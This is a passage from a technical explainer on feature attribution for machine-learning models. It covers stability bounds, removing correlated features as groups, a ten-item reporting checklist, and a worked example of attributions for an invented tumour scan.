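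The logistic regression with weights of 5, 0, 3 and 1 has L = √35/4 = 1.48. If its first two features are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9, Lin and colleagues' formula gives M = 1.54. For conditional fill-in, g is then 4.56, about three times as large as for the other rules, because a small change in x₁ also changes the values that the generator draws for x₂. Conditional attributions also changed the most in Lin and colleagues' simulation with two identical features.

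Lin and colleagues describe these limits as conservative. With the constant baseline, moving the input by a distance of 1 gives a limit of 4 × 1.48 = 5.9 on how far the attributions can move. But each Shapley value for a probability lies between −1 and 1, so two sets of four can't be more than 4 apart. A more informative check is to add a little noise to the input, recompute the attributions and measure how far they move. For networks not yet trained, Lin and colleagues found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the attributions steadier.

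### Removing correlated features together

The last check is to remove strongly correlated features as a group as well as singly. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.9, the model outputs x₁ and both features equal 2. Removing them lowers the output by these amounts:

| Removed | Marginal fill-in | Conditional fill-in |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 0.2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The two rules give scores for x₁ that differ by a factor of ten, but they give the same score for the pair. Their scores match for any group that is independent of all the other features, because the group's distribution given those features is the same as its overall distribution. For the scores to match, marginal fill-in must copy the whole group from one record. Grouping can therefore remove the difference, but the score no longer shows which member of the group the model uses.

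Removing features one at a time can miss a lot, as the experiment with handwritten digits shows. When Covert and colleagues used the surrogate both to explain and to test, ranking pixels this way gave a deletion score of only 0.43, compared with 3.15 for Shapley values. They suggest that strong correlations between pixels are responsible.

The investigator should choose the groups before seeing any attributions. A table of correlations is a good start, but it can miss relationships such as x₂ = x₁², so columns calculated from one another belong in the same group whatever their correlation. The investigator can then compute Shapley values with each group as a single feature, which also reduces computation. Sorting 20 features into six groups reduces the number of subsets from 1,048,576 to 64.

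### What to report

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. It covers the model and the output explained, the features and how the study displays their scores, the baseline, the value function, the sampling, the method's mathematical properties, its computational budget and random seeds, and its known failures. It also includes a measure of faithfulness or stability and at least one randomisation test, such as replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and checking that the attributions change. It does not include a second removal rule or a control mask.

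They argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the only correct one. That is reasonable for a score, which has no meaning without its baseline. But readers usually want a conclusion, such as that the network relies on the tumour. A conclusion that holds for only one of several equally defensible baselines is weak, even if the report names the baseline.

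For the invented scan, a report could state the following:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Probability of "tumour" from one named network |
| Feature | The tumour, as a radiologist outlined it, removed as one region |
| Question | What the network does when healthy tissue replaces the tumour |
| Main rule | Pixel averages of healthy scans: 0.92 falls to 0.12 |
| Control for the main rule | Same fill over an equal healthy area: 0.91 |
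| Other rule | Black pixels: 0.92 falls to 0.41 |
| Control for the other rule | Equal healthy area blackened: 0.47 |
| Label counts | With healthy areas blackened, "tumour" labels fall from 50 to 22 of 100 scans; not counted for the average fill |
| Seeds | One network, not retrained |

These entries show that the conclusion depends on the average fill alone, because the black patch failed its control. They also show that one control area on one scan supports that fill, and that another copy of the network might behave differently.
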